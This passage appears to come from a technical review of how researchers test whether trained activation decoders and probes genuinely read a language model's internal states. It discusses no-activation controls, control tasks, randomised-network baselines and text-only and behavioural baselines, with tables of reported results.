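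Few-shot patching puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the inserted vector. The examples show the model the format and the kind of answer expected without changing any weights. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, Llama2-7B's score on colours fell from 37% without examples to 5% with them. However, the prompt without examples offered two colours to choose from, while the prompt with examples left the answer open. To isolate the effect of the examples, both prompts have to offer the same choices.

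The next step is to fit a small map for the vector while keeping the language model frozen. Pepper and colleagues compared several such adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of the vectors came from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of directions called features, ideally with one meaning each. The others came from prompts such as "Tell me about [topic]", with the average over all topics subtracted. The table gives the loss on held-out examples, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct description.

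| Adapter | Parameters | Loss on features | Loss on Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vector inserted unchanged) | 0 | 4.83 | 3.86 |
| Scaling | 1 | 4.54 | 3.52 |
| Scaling and bias | 4,097 | 1.79 | 1.37 |
| Scaling, bias and a rank-64 matrix | About 528,000 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| Full matrix and bias | 16.8 million | 1.74 | 1.16 |

Scaling corrects the vector's length and improves the loss only slightly. Adding the bias accounts for about 85% of the best adapter's improvement on features and about 80% on topics. The bias is the same for every vector, so it can't carry information about any particular one. It can supply the format and common answers, and it can work like an instruction that helps the frozen model interpret any vector it receives. The 85% therefore doesn't measure how much of the improvement would remain without activations.

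Retrieval scores help to distinguish these possibilities. Pepper and colleagues checked whether a generated description was closest to the correct topic out of about 50,000. Given six attempts per vector, the untrained model succeeded 1.3% of the time, scaling with a bias reached 79.4%, and the full matrix reached 93.7%. No fixed answer could be right about more than one topic. So on Llama, the frozen model could extract most of these topics once it had 4,097 extra parameters, and the 1.3% is a poor measure of its ability to read them.

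That result depends on the model. With the same kind of data, scaling and a bias gave 46.9% on Gemma-2-9B but only 8.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B, while the full matrix gave 81.3% and 52.6%. A matrix can treat each direction in the vector differently, and this was evidently necessary on Qwen. Researchers can't assume a simple adapter will recover most of the gain on a new model.

A larger adapter can also memorise its training data. On features, the full matrix reached a loss of 0.64 on training examples but 1.74 on new ones. To test whether adapters learned something more general, Pepper and colleagues trained them on Wikipedia topics and then used them to describe features. They scored each description by having the model write texts to match it and counting how often the feature became active. The untrained model scored 30.1%, the adapter with scaling and a bias 39.3%, and the full matrix 22.1%.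 Much of what the full matrix had learned was specific to Wikipedia topics and made its descriptions of features worse.

Pepper and colleagues trained Activation Oracles on the same datasets using rank-4 LoRA, which adds small adapters inside the decoder. These oracles scored 81.6% on Wikipedia topics and 62.3% on features, compared with 82.9% and 59.2% for an adapter on a frozen model. Changing the decoder's weights made little difference here. Both tests involve describing a single vector, though, and an oracle that answers varied questions about long sequences may benefit more.

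Comparing the decoder with a probe trained on the same labels, which uses no language model, isolates what the decoder's knowledge and its ability to write answers add to the labelled data. Pepper and colleagues ran a related test on questions with an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", for example, a model can represent Plato internally without writing his name. They searched for such names at many layers and word positions. The untrained model found 56.4% of them, linear probes 85.6% and the trained adapter 91.0%. The adapter therefore led the untrained model by about 35 points but the trained probes by only about 5, although the probes could only choose from a fixed set of names.

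### Removing the activations

A no-activation control tests the trained decoder with blank, random or mismatched activations in place of the real ones. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends it as a standard check, because the decoder can sometimes answer from its own weights. Each of these replacements can give a misleading result.

A decoder's training may not have included blank inputs. LIT overwrites the placeholder, so a researcher can insert zeros there, but the decoder may respond with nonsense. It would then score lower than it could by guessing sensibly, and the drop from its normal score would exaggerate how much the decoder reads from activations. An Activation Oracle can't take a zero vector because its formula divides by the vector's length, so the researcher has to skip the addition and leave the ordinary question mark in place. A decoder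 trained without activations from the start would give a better estimate of guessing.

Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter with scaling and a bias on feature descriptions written in capital letters, then varied the strength of the input vector. At a strength of 0.5, all outputs were in capitals and 12.6% matched their features. At 2.1, 80% were in capitals and 42.8% matched. At 5.5, only 1.4% were in capitals and 24.6% matched. The format came from the bias, while accurate content needed a reasonably strong vector. Even a weak vector carries some information, so the 12.6% isn't a pure guessing rate.

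Shuffling gives each question the activations from another test item. The vectors are realistic, so the decoder is on familiar ground. They also contain a specific wrong answer, and a decoder that reads well will report it. If a share p(k) of the items has answer k, a perfect reader with randomly shuffled vectors is right with probability

Σ p(k)²

The best fixed guess is right with probability max p(k), which is always at least as high as a perfect reader's score on shuffled vectors. In the example with 100 countries, the perfect reader would score about 5% on shuffled vectors, while answering "the euro" every time would score 20%. Subtracting the shuffled score from the real one would therefore attribute to reading 15 points that the decoder could have got by guessing. Shuffling gives a poor estimate of the score without the vectors, though it is a good way to show that answers depend on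 them.

Random vectors of the same length as real activations don't obviously change the scale of the input or give the decoder a specific wrong answer. But a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost at right angles to any given activation, with a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Real activations are far from random. Over 90% of the variance in Pepper and colleagues' topic vectors is in about 200 dimensions, where a random vector would have only about 5% of its squared length. Random vectors may therefore be unusual input for the decoder, just as zeros may be. Drawing them with the same average and correlations as real activations makes the control more realistic.

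Even a well-designed control can miss guesses that depend on the activations. When Li and colleagues tested LIT on the invented people with shuffled facts, it gave the original country, which fitted the name, 94% of the time. It had presumably recovered the name from the activations and guessed the country from it. On the unshuffled facts, such a decoder would score well with activations and badly without them, even though it had extracted only the name.

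### Comparison with the unpatched prompt

Chen and colleagues' relevancy score for SelfIE already compares a word's probability with and without the inserted vector. Gong and colleagues use a more specific reference point. They give the target model a phrase about purple broccoli and store the vector at "broccoli". In the patched prompt, they ask whether the colour of x is green or purple, with the stored vector in place of x. They then ask the same question about "broccoli" in plain text, without patching, to get the model's default answer for broccoli.

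The change in log-odds measures how far the vector moves the answer:

log [P(purple | patched) / P(green | patched)] − log [P(purple | unpatched) / P(green | unpatched)]

If the probability of "purple" rises from 1% to 30%, the model still answers "green", but the measure is about 3.7. The vector has clearly influenced the output, but a test that counts only final answers would miss this. Gong and colleagues found that patching was on average 18.84% less likely to produce the colour in the context when the model strongly expected another one.

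Their method, BALOR, corrects for such expectations by changing the raw scores from which the model chooses each word:

new score = (1 + α) × patched score − α × unpatched score

The number α sets the strength of BALOR's correction. On colours, BALOR raised the rate of correct answers from 23% to 56% with Llama3-8B and from 39% to 72% with Llama3.2-1B. Fine-tuning raised the larger model's rate to 43% but lowered the smaller model's to 22%, a drop that Gong and colleagues attribute to conflicts between the training and test data. A trained decoder should therefore have to beat an untrained copy that uses this correction, which needs no new weights.

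The correction can also produce right answers for the wrong reason. In every item of this test, the correct answer is the option to which the model assigns a lower probability. If the inserted vector carried no information, not even that the object was broccoli, the patched prompt might favour neither colour. Subtracting the usual preference for green would then produce "purple", and the test would count it as faithful reading. Adding items about green broccoli would expose this, because the same subtraction would push the model towards the wrong colour.

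## Decoder capacity, control tasks and randomised models

A decoder's answers can depend on the activations even when the target model computed almost none of what the decoder reports. Suppose a researcher gives each of 200 countries a vector of 4,096 random numbers, which contains no information about currencies. The 200 vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent, so a linear probe can fit any assignment of currencies to countries perfectly. The probe scores 100% when tested on the same countries, and it fails when the vectors are blank or swapped. It would therefore pass a no-activation control, although all its information about currencies came from the training labels.

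Testing on new countries would expose this probe. Such a test is often hard to arrange with language data because the same words appear in training and test sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019) explain in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves everything in its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish a property that a representation encodes from one that a reader can merely compute from it. A fine-tuned language model can compute far more than a linear probe, so it is harder to tell from its scores which properties the representation encodes.

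### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can memorise. They used activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers, and trained probes to tag each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If "run" draws the adjective tag, it keeps that tag in both "they run" and "a run". Common tags stay common, because the researchers drew them in proportion to their real frequency. Grammar and context can't help with these labels, so a probe has to recognise the word and recall its tag. The comparison gives

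selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, suppose a test has 100 words, 90 of which appeared in training, and a guess matches an arbitrary tag 10% of the time. A probe that memorised all 90 familiar words would get those and about one of the other ten right, for a control score of 91%. A probe that could memorise only 60 would also get about four of the remaining 40 right, for a score of 64%. If both score 97% on the real tags, their selectivities are 6 and 33 points, and memorisation is a much less likely explanation for the second probe's 97%.

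Hewitt and Liang's own results on ELMo's first layer follow the same pattern.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Arbitrary tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by over 21 points on the arbitrary one. Reducing the layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, left selectivity at 4.1.

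The probes also made different mistakes. The one with a hidden layer often tagged proper names ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that it found signs of a plural and signs of a proper name separately and then combined them, which a linear probe is less able to do. If so, the probe computed some of its output itself rather than reading it from the representation.

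Selectivity can also change which representation looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer reached 97.2% accuracy and its second 96.6%. A network with ELMo's word embeddings but an untrained recurrent layer reached 96.3%, so training the layers that process context added less than a point of accuracy. But the second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what ELMo learned about grammar.

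A probe with low selectivity could have memorised its answers, but it may not have done so. In a task that required finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7, while a simpler bilinear probe scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function can't recover some of the information about syntax, and that researchers may sometimes want the stronger probe.

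Barez and colleagues warn that a decoder trained on too few or too similar examples may memorise superficial links between vectors and explanations. The risk is greatest when training and test questions share subjects, which may be the case when an Activation Oracle is tested on Pan and colleagues' six relations.

### Does a stronger reader give a better estimate?

Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 against handicapping the probe. As Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, summarises their position, the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds about a property. The reasoning comes from information theory. Let z be the property, h the activations and H(z) the uncertainty about z before anyone sees h. A probe that assigns probability q(z|h) to the right answer has an average loss of −log₂ q(z|h) bits. On new data, this loss can't be lower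 in expectation than the uncertainty that remains once h is known, so

I(z; h) ≥ H(z) − loss

where I(z; h) is the information that h carries about z. A better probe has a lower loss and brings the estimate closer to the true value, while a weak probe just underestimates it. By this standard, a decoder with 8 billion parameters is a better instrument than a linear probe, and a decoder's win over a probe is no cause for suspicion.

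The same theory limits what a win can show. The target computes h from its input text x, so I(z; h) can't exceed I(z; x), and a target that only copied its input would do as well as one that understood it. Pimentel and colleagues therefore subtract the information that survives some control function c:

gain = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

The function might keep only the identity of the word at each position. If a decoder receives the activations for an entire input, the word identities determine those activations, so the true gain is zero at best. The gain can be positive when the decoder receives fewer positions than the target did, as in LIT's persona test.

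A real decoder might still score higher on the activations than on word identities, because the target has already done some of the computing. That difference is about how easily a reader can extract the property, which Voita and Titov (2020) proposed to measure directly. Belinkov describes their measure as the minimum description length of a code that transmits the labels to someone who already has the representations. One way to compute it is to send the labels in blocks. The reader predicts each block after training on the earlier ones, and every label costs −log₂ of the probability it received. Suppose two readers each learn 1,000 yes-or-no labels, paying 1 bit per label until they have learned the task and 0.2 bits afterwards. If one needs 100 labels and the other 800, their totals are

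100 × 1 + 900 × 0.2 = 280 bits

800 × 1 + 200 × 0.2 = 840 bits

Both readers end up about 97% accurate, so comparing final accuracy would miss the difference. Hewitt and Liang describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and Bowman that supports this approach. Untrained networks almost matched trained ones on part-of-speech tagging, but the trained networks were clearly ahead when the probes had less training data.

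A decoder's description length depends on how the code counts complexity. Sending LIT's roughly 84 million trained parameters at 16 bits each would take about 1.3 billion bits, while 64,000 answers of 1,000 bits each take only 64 million. A code that included the weights would therefore always favour the probe. Sending labels in blocks counts only the examples a reader needs, but a pretrained decoder may need few because it already has the relevant knowledge. Its description length becomes informative when the researcher compares it with the same decoder's description length on other vectors, such as word embeddings or activations from a random network.

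Researchers disagree less about controls than about capacity. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz found control functions and control tasks almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments. In another 2020 paper, Pimentel and colleagues themselves asked researchers to report the trade-off between accuracy and complexity across a range of probes, and called for probes that are simple and accurate.

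Control tasks also rest on the assumption that the control score measures only the reader's capacity. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2 (117 million parameters). They compared two probes with a method closer to a trained decoder, in which GPT-2 answers the question after a trained prefix (adjustable vectors placed before the text). They then repeated the experiments with random weights in GPT-2.

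| GPT-2 weights and reader | Real tags (%) | Arbitrary tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| Pretrained, multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Pretrained, linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Random, prefix | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Random, multilayer probe | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
| Random, linear probe | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

The multilayer probe's score on arbitrary tags fell by 24 points when only the representation changed, so a control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. Presumably the pretrained activations make words easier to recognise, which helps with any task based on word identity.

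The prefix also ranks differently under the two controls. It has the lowest selectivity on pretrained GPT-2, but on random GPT-2 it barely beats a constant guess of the most common tag (12.6%), which Li, Cotterell and Sachan take as evidence that the prefix learns little of the task by itself. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because GPT-2 is both the target and the reader in their method. Randomising its weights therefore destroys the reader too, but leaves the probes intact. A fair test of a decoder would randomise only the target.

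The prefix results are also evidence against using the number of trained parameters to measure capacity, because a frozen GPT-2 with a prefix learned more arbitrary tags than the multilayer probe did. Lowering the rank of a decoder's LoRA matrices is the nearest equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's ten hidden units, but it restricts only what fine-tuning can add. The decoder keeps all the computation it learned in its original training.

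### Replacing the target with a random network

A random network is a useful comparison because it has the target's architecture and receives the same text, but it has learned nothing. If an interpretability method gives equally good results on both networks, those results aren't evidence of anything the target learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

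| Version of the target | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
| All weights redrawn at random | The mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| All weights redrawn except the embeddings | The same, plus the trained vectors for input and output tokens |
| Step 0 | The model's actual weights before training |
| Noise inputs | The trained weights, but with a new random vector for every token, so that a word never looks the same twice |

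The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama-3.1-70B wrote an explanation of each feature from text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge which marked tokens in other examples activated the feature. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for these judgements overlapped across the layers for the trained and randomised versions, while the version with noise inputs stayed near chance. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activations about equally well for trained and randomised models.

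The scores of trained and randomised models don't always overlap. Randomised versions of the smallest models scored lower, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of score clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. Autoencoders also found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in randomised ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many meaningful concepts appear only rarely in text, so the input already has the kind of sparse structure that an autoencoder is designed to find.

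Another measure did separate the models. For each feature, let p(t) be the share of its total activation that falls on token t. Its entropy is

−Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A feature that responds only to "Italy" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way, which suggests their features mostly detected particular tokens. The explanations of those features could still be correct. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network performs a basic computation, such as preserving the structure of its input, and that the autoencoder's features may be a faithful interpretation of it.

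Flexible alignment maps can fail more severely. To argue that a network implements an algorithm, some researchers fit a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then check that changes to one have the expected effects on the other. According to Barez and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues (2025) found that a sufficiently complex map can align even a randomly initialised network with the chosen algorithm. The structure that the researcher attributes to the network then comes from the map. Barez and colleagues suspect that small test sets are part of the reason a non-linear reader can seem to extract a property from noise.

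To apply this control to a trained decoder, the researcher has to train a second decoder on the random network's activations, starting from the same pretrained copy and using the same examples and amount of tuning. This roughly doubles the compute needed for training. If the researcher only swapped the target at test time, a LIT decoder trained only on Llama's activations would probably fail on the random network's simply because they were unfamiliar. The random network can't write sensible dialogues, so both targets should process text that the trained model wrote.

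The new decoder may score well above chance on the random target. The target's vector at "Italy" still identifies the word, so the decoder could learn to answer "the euro". In the persona test, attention with random weights still mixes earlier tokens into later positions, so some trace of a hidden instruction could reach the user's message. The first decoder's lead over the new one is the evidence that the target's training made a difference.

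The choice of randomisation affects that lead. Heap and colleagues found that models with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did, particularly in the size of the autoencoders' outputs on larger models. They suggest that this is because redrawing preserves the scale of the weights. Shuffling the entries within each weight matrix would preserve their exact values. Step-0 weights are useful for separating distinctions that a probe can decode before training from those that become easier to decode during it, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) does.

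*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps the trained model but compresses each activation into 64 random combinations of its numbers. This is a much milder control, because the compressed vector retains some of what the model learned. A good score with the compressed vectors could simply mean that the information is spread widely across the activation.

Researchers can also compare the target with a model trained for a different purpose. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained two groups of small models on identical sequences of brackets, one to predict the type of the most recent unclosed bracket and the other to predict how deeply the brackets were nested. Jiang then probed both for bracket type, on a test set where counting brackets or looking at the last four tokens would give exactly 50% accuracy. In the third of four layers, the probe scored 96% on transformers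 from the first group and 54% on those from the second. Because the probe and the inputs were the same, the 42-point difference came from what the models had learned to do. The difference did not reappear in pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters. Belinkov also cites experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered properties that were of no use for the target's own task, so a model trained for a different purpose may still encode the probed property incidentally.

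### Control tasks for free-text answers

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks assign labels to individual words. Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences. Answers to open questions resemble word labels even less. Two recent papers extend control tasks to longer sequences.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, patched activations from a model's written-out reasoning into a run where it had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether the patched run got the answer right, and trained linear probes to predict this label. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by working out an activation's position. The researchers built two controls for this:

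- The origin control gives every activation at the same position one fixed random label. A probe can learn these labels only by recovering the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but the labels no longer depend on the question.

The table shows each probe's AUC, averaged over 25 tasks.

| Target model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
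|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Success rates by position account for only a small part of the probes' lead over chance (0.5). On one task, involving judgements about causes, Qwen's probe reached only 0.524, slightly below its origin control, which an average across tasks would have hidden.

Jiang shuffled whole trajectories, pairing the activations from one sequence with the complete series of labels from another. In one task, the label at each step records whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, so neighbouring labels are related. Shuffling them one by one would destroy that relationship and make the control unrealistic. Average control accuracy on this task stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% over ten shuffles and three versions of each model, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

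Hewitt and Liang's arbitrary labels measure how well a decoder can memorise, but shuffled labels don't. Jiang's shuffled trajectories have no pattern that carries over to new sequences, beyond what position predicts, so even a decoder that memorised all its training data would score at the baseline. A higher control score would point to a leak or a shortcut. To measure memorisation, a control must give each item the same arbitrary label in training and testing, as Hewitt and Liang do for words and Mehrafarin and Konstas do for positions.

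A decoder that writes free text needs both a control task and a randomised model. To test how well the decoder can memorise answers, a researcher could shuffle the real answers among subjects, so that Italy's currency becomes the yen throughout the training and test data, and train a copy of the decoder on them. The test would use new sentences about the same countries. The shuffled answers are still real currencies, so they have the usual format and length, and the same scoring rule works for both decoders.

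To check for shortcuts in the persona data, the researcher could shuffle answers among dialogues with the same user message. All the answers about one dialogue should be reassigned as a group. Otherwise the control decoder might have to describe one assistant as both boastful and shy, which would make its task harder for reasons unrelated to the activations.

Selectivity has another problem when the decoder is pretrained. A decoder that can already name Italy's currency will probably learn the real answers faster than the arbitrary ones, whatever the activations contain, so high selectivity could reflect what the decoder learned in pretraining.

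Running both tasks on a random target as well can help. Let A be accuracy, and suppose the decoders get these results:

| Target | Real answers (%) | Arbitrary answers (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Random | 65 | 45 | 20 |

[A(trained, real) − A(trained, arbitrary)] − [A(random, real) − A(random, arbitrary)] = 30 − 20 = 10

The trained target raises the score on real answers by 15 points. It also raises the score on arbitrary answers by 5, presumably because it makes countries easier to recognise. The remaining 10 points are specific to the real currencies and can't come from knowledge that helps the decoder equally on both targets. This calculation assumes that the effects are additive, which becomes unreliable when any of the four scores is close to 100% or chance.

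## Baselines that see the text or the behaviour

A researcher who has a model's activations nearly always has the text that produced them, and can ask any language model about that text without training a decoder. A decoder is therefore most valuable when its answers can't be inferred from the text. A no-activation control doesn't test for this, because a decoder would pass it by recovering the words "the World Cup winner Italy" from the activations and then answering the currency question as any language model would.

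### Privileged information

Li and colleagues call information about a model privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting, which covers only the model's inputs and outputs. A text-only baseline gets the target model's input and the question. A behavioural baseline also learns from examples of the target model's outputs.

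Let x be the input text, θ the target's weights and z the right answer. For the question about Italy's currency,

z = g(x)

The answer depends only on the text and on general knowledge, so a well-informed reader of the text can get full marks whatever happens inside the target. A question can test for privileged information only if

z = g(x, θ)

so that two models given the same text can have different right answers. "Which currency will this model name?" is such a question, because fine-tuning could teach one copy of Llama that Italy uses the yen.

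Questions that depend only on the text can still show whether the target has discarded information about its input by a given layer, as Li and colleagues point out, but they can't show whether the target has added anything.

### Llama with the text alone

For the six relations in the LatentQA comparison, Li and colleagues gave an untrained model the input text followed by the question, with no activations. They used Llama and Ministral, which both have 8 billion parameters. The decoder was always a version of the target model, and Patchscopes benefited from the any-layer rule. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

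| Target and method | Currency | Food | Position | Sport | Company | Constellation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, text only | 82 | 58 | 59 | 76 | 67 | 43 | 64 |
| Llama, LIT | 79 | 45 | 66 | 84 | 67 | 41 | 64 |
| Llama, Patchscopes | 31 | 21 | 41 | 73 | 32 | 28 | 38 |
| Ministral, text only | 85 | 45 | 57 | 83 | 68 | 67 | 68 |
| Ministral, LIT | 77 | 48 | 59 | 78 | 67 | 39 | 61 |
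| Ministral, Patchscopes | 14 | 1 | 22 | 61 | 47 | 15 | 27 |

LIT beats Patchscopes by 26 points on Llama and 34 on Ministral. It does no better than plain text on Llama and 7 points worse on Ministral. On Llama, LIT does better than text on athletes' positions and sports, but on Ministral it does worse than text on sports. Differences of this size are also sensitive to how the questions are worded. When Li and colleagues reworded the questions without changing their meaning, LIT's accuracy fell by 4.4 points on average, and one rewording cut a score on foods by as much as 60%.

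LIT never received the text, so it had to get the subject from the activation vectors. The tie on Llama therefore doesn't show that LIT fails to read activations. But it also doesn't establish whether the answer "euro" came from the target model or from LIT's own weights, because both models encode the same facts.

The text-only baseline also effectively has access to the target's activations. Because the text comes before the question, an untrained copy of Llama given the phrase about Italy computes essentially the same vectors that a researcher would extract from the target. *Building Better Activation Oracles* makes this point about its own text-only control. A LIT decoder therefore has no information that this baseline lacks, and could outperform it only by using the same information better. To find out whether activations contain something the text doesn't, a researcher also needs a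 text-only baseline with different weights.

### Answering from recovered text

Li and colleagues tested whether text inversion (answering from text recovered from the activations) could produce LIT's scores:

1. They trained a copy of Llama as an inverter, which takes the layer-15 activations for a whole passage and reconstructs the passage. The training set had 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text.
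2. They ran the target on the phrases from the six relations, which were not in the inverter's training data, and had the inverter reconstruct each phrase from its activations.
3. They gave the reconstruction and the question to a version of Llama that received no activations. The 20-token limit on answers still applied.

The reconstructions were almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures the overlap in short word sequences between two texts.

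For step 3, Li and colleagues used an untrained Llama and one they had fine-tuned on the LatentQA data, with text in place of activations. They then repeated the experiment with Ministral in every role.

| Method | Currency | Food | Position | Sport | Company | Constellation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LIT on layer 15 | 78 | 30 | 68 | 83 | 66 | 42 | 61 |
| Llama, untrained, recovered text | 82 | 59 | 58 | 76 | 68 | 42 | 64 |
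| Llama, trained on LatentQA as text, recovered text | 79 | 52 | 52 | 39 | 55 | 46 | 54 |
| Ministral, LIT on layer 15 | 80 | 52 | 60 | 78 | 69 | 40 | 63 |
| Ministral, untrained, recovered text | 86 | 50 | 55 | 83 | 69 | 67 | 68 |
| Ministral, trained on LatentQA as text, recovered text | 83 | 46 | 40 | 77 | 54 | 60 | 60 |

An untrained Llama given text recovered by an inverter matches the 64% that LIT averages over layers 1 to 15. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered text could carry extra information about the target's internals, but they consider this unlikely because they trained the inverter to reproduce the original text exactly.

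The experiment shows that the shortcut would work, but it doesn't show that LIT uses it. The inverter trained on hundreds of times as many examples as LIT, and for somewhat longer (at least 96 GPU-hours, compared with 72). LIT's training also doesn't require it to reproduce whole passages word for word. There is more reason to suspect Activation Oracles of using the shortcut, because context prediction trains them to recover text.

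Text inversion is harder when the decoder gets fewer activations. The best inverter scored 13 on BLEU when it was given only the last token's vector. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which keeps the structure but gets the name wrong. But a poor reconstruction can still contain the word a question depends on, and an untrained Llama answered about 30% of the questions correctly from such reconstructions. This was three times the score of Patchscopes with a single attempt from the same layer.

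### The same training with text in place of activations

The Llama fine-tuned on LatentQA as text is a matched-training control. It starts from the same model as LIT and trains on the same questions and answers, but receives text instead of activations. LIT's 10-point lead over this control (64% to 54%) could appear to come from access to activations.

The untrained Llama scored 64% from the same reconstructions, which rules out that reading. The reconstructions contained enough information for that score, and the fine-tuned Llama used it less well. A control that performs worse after training is a poor estimate of what text can provide. Researchers should compare a decoder with the best text-only baseline they can build, whether or not its training matches the decoder's.

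Training on the LatentQA data lowered the text-reading model's score by 10 points. If the data had taught facts about currencies and constellations, or which answers are common, that score should have risen. With activations, the same training left LIT far ahead of untrained patching along the same route. This suggests that LIT gained mainly from learning to use the inserted vectors.

Most of the control's shortfall comes from one relation, athletes' sports. Fine-tuning cut Llama's score on it from 76% to 39%, about 60% of the total drop across the six relations. Over the other five, the fine-tuned Llama averages 57%, the same as LIT on layer 15. The large drop on sports didn't recur on Ministral, where the fine-tuned model's average was 1 to 3 points below LIT's.

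If the 20-token limit penalises wordy untrained models, the untrained Llama's 64% understates what it could answer from text, and LIT may be behind it rather than level with it. The limit may also have lowered the fine-tuned model's score, because LatentQA training shortens answers but encourages full sentences that repeat the question. One LIT answer repeated a long description of a battalion and was cut off just before the country's name. Scoring all the answers again with a longer limit would show how much the limit matters.

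Matching LIT's training exactly with a text control is difficult. Where LIT's training data masks the instruction, the control can include it, but this gives the control more information than LIT had. If the control also leaves the instruction out, the model is trained to answer questions about something it can't see, which rewards guessing. A careful experiment would run both versions.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a similar control for oracles. The researchers trained a model on the same objective but gave it all the text up to the relevant point instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle in a single early run, which they consider too uncertain to be strong evidence. They write that if the result held on every task, oracles would be no more useful for monitoring than a model that reads the text. An oracle could still show whether a particular activation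 contains certain information, or help audit a different model.

### A system prompt that the baseline doesn't receive

In Pan and colleagues' persona test, the decoder beat GPT-4 at identifying a hidden persona, but GPT-4 saw only the visible conversation. The system prompt, which named the persona, is part of the target's input, so the name isn't privileged information under Li and colleagues' definition. GPT-4's lower score therefore doesn't show that the decoder found anything beyond the input.

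Any claim about privileged information has to specify what the baseline receives. Comparing the decoder with a baseline that sees only the visible conversation tests whether the hidden prompt has left traces in the activations, while a baseline that sees the whole input tests whether the decoder adds anything to that input. On the persona question, a baseline with the whole input would be right almost every time, so the decoder could not outperform it.

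A better question would be one that can't be answered from the prompt alone. Suppose a system prompt tells the target to deny that it is an AI, and a user sincerely asks whether it is one. Someone who reads the prompt knows the instruction but not whether this target will obey it, which depends on the weights. If a decoder predicted the reply more accurately than a reader of the whole input, that would be better evidence of privileged access.

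Researchers can also keep the entire input fixed and change the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The researchers trained a decoder on the original model's activations and applied it unchanged to three fine-tuned copies, each with a different word. The chat template and the user's message were identical, but the decoder gave three different answers. Text inversion can't explain this, because the same text would have produced the same answer each time. It might still be possible to infer the words from the models' behaviour, since their replies contain clues.

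### Predicting the target from its behaviour

A behavioural predictor is a second model that learns from the target's inputs and outputs. It tests whether an observer without access to the target's internals could have learned the same thing as the interpretability method.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Looking Inward* to study introspection in language models. They asked each target model to predict properties of its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They then fine-tuned a different model on the target's behaviour and asked it the same questions about the target. If the target can draw on its own internal states, it should predict its behaviour better than the other model can. It should have no such advantage if both models only learn patterns from the training examples.

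In two comparisons, models predicting themselves scored 48.5% and 49.4%, while other models predicting them scored 31.8% and 36.6%. Lack of data doesn't seem to explain the gap, because one of the other models levelled off at 35.2% when given more training examples. Self-prediction had no advantage on a task about sycophancy, however (the scores were 74.5% and 76.5%), so some facts about a model are evidently just as easy for another model to learn.

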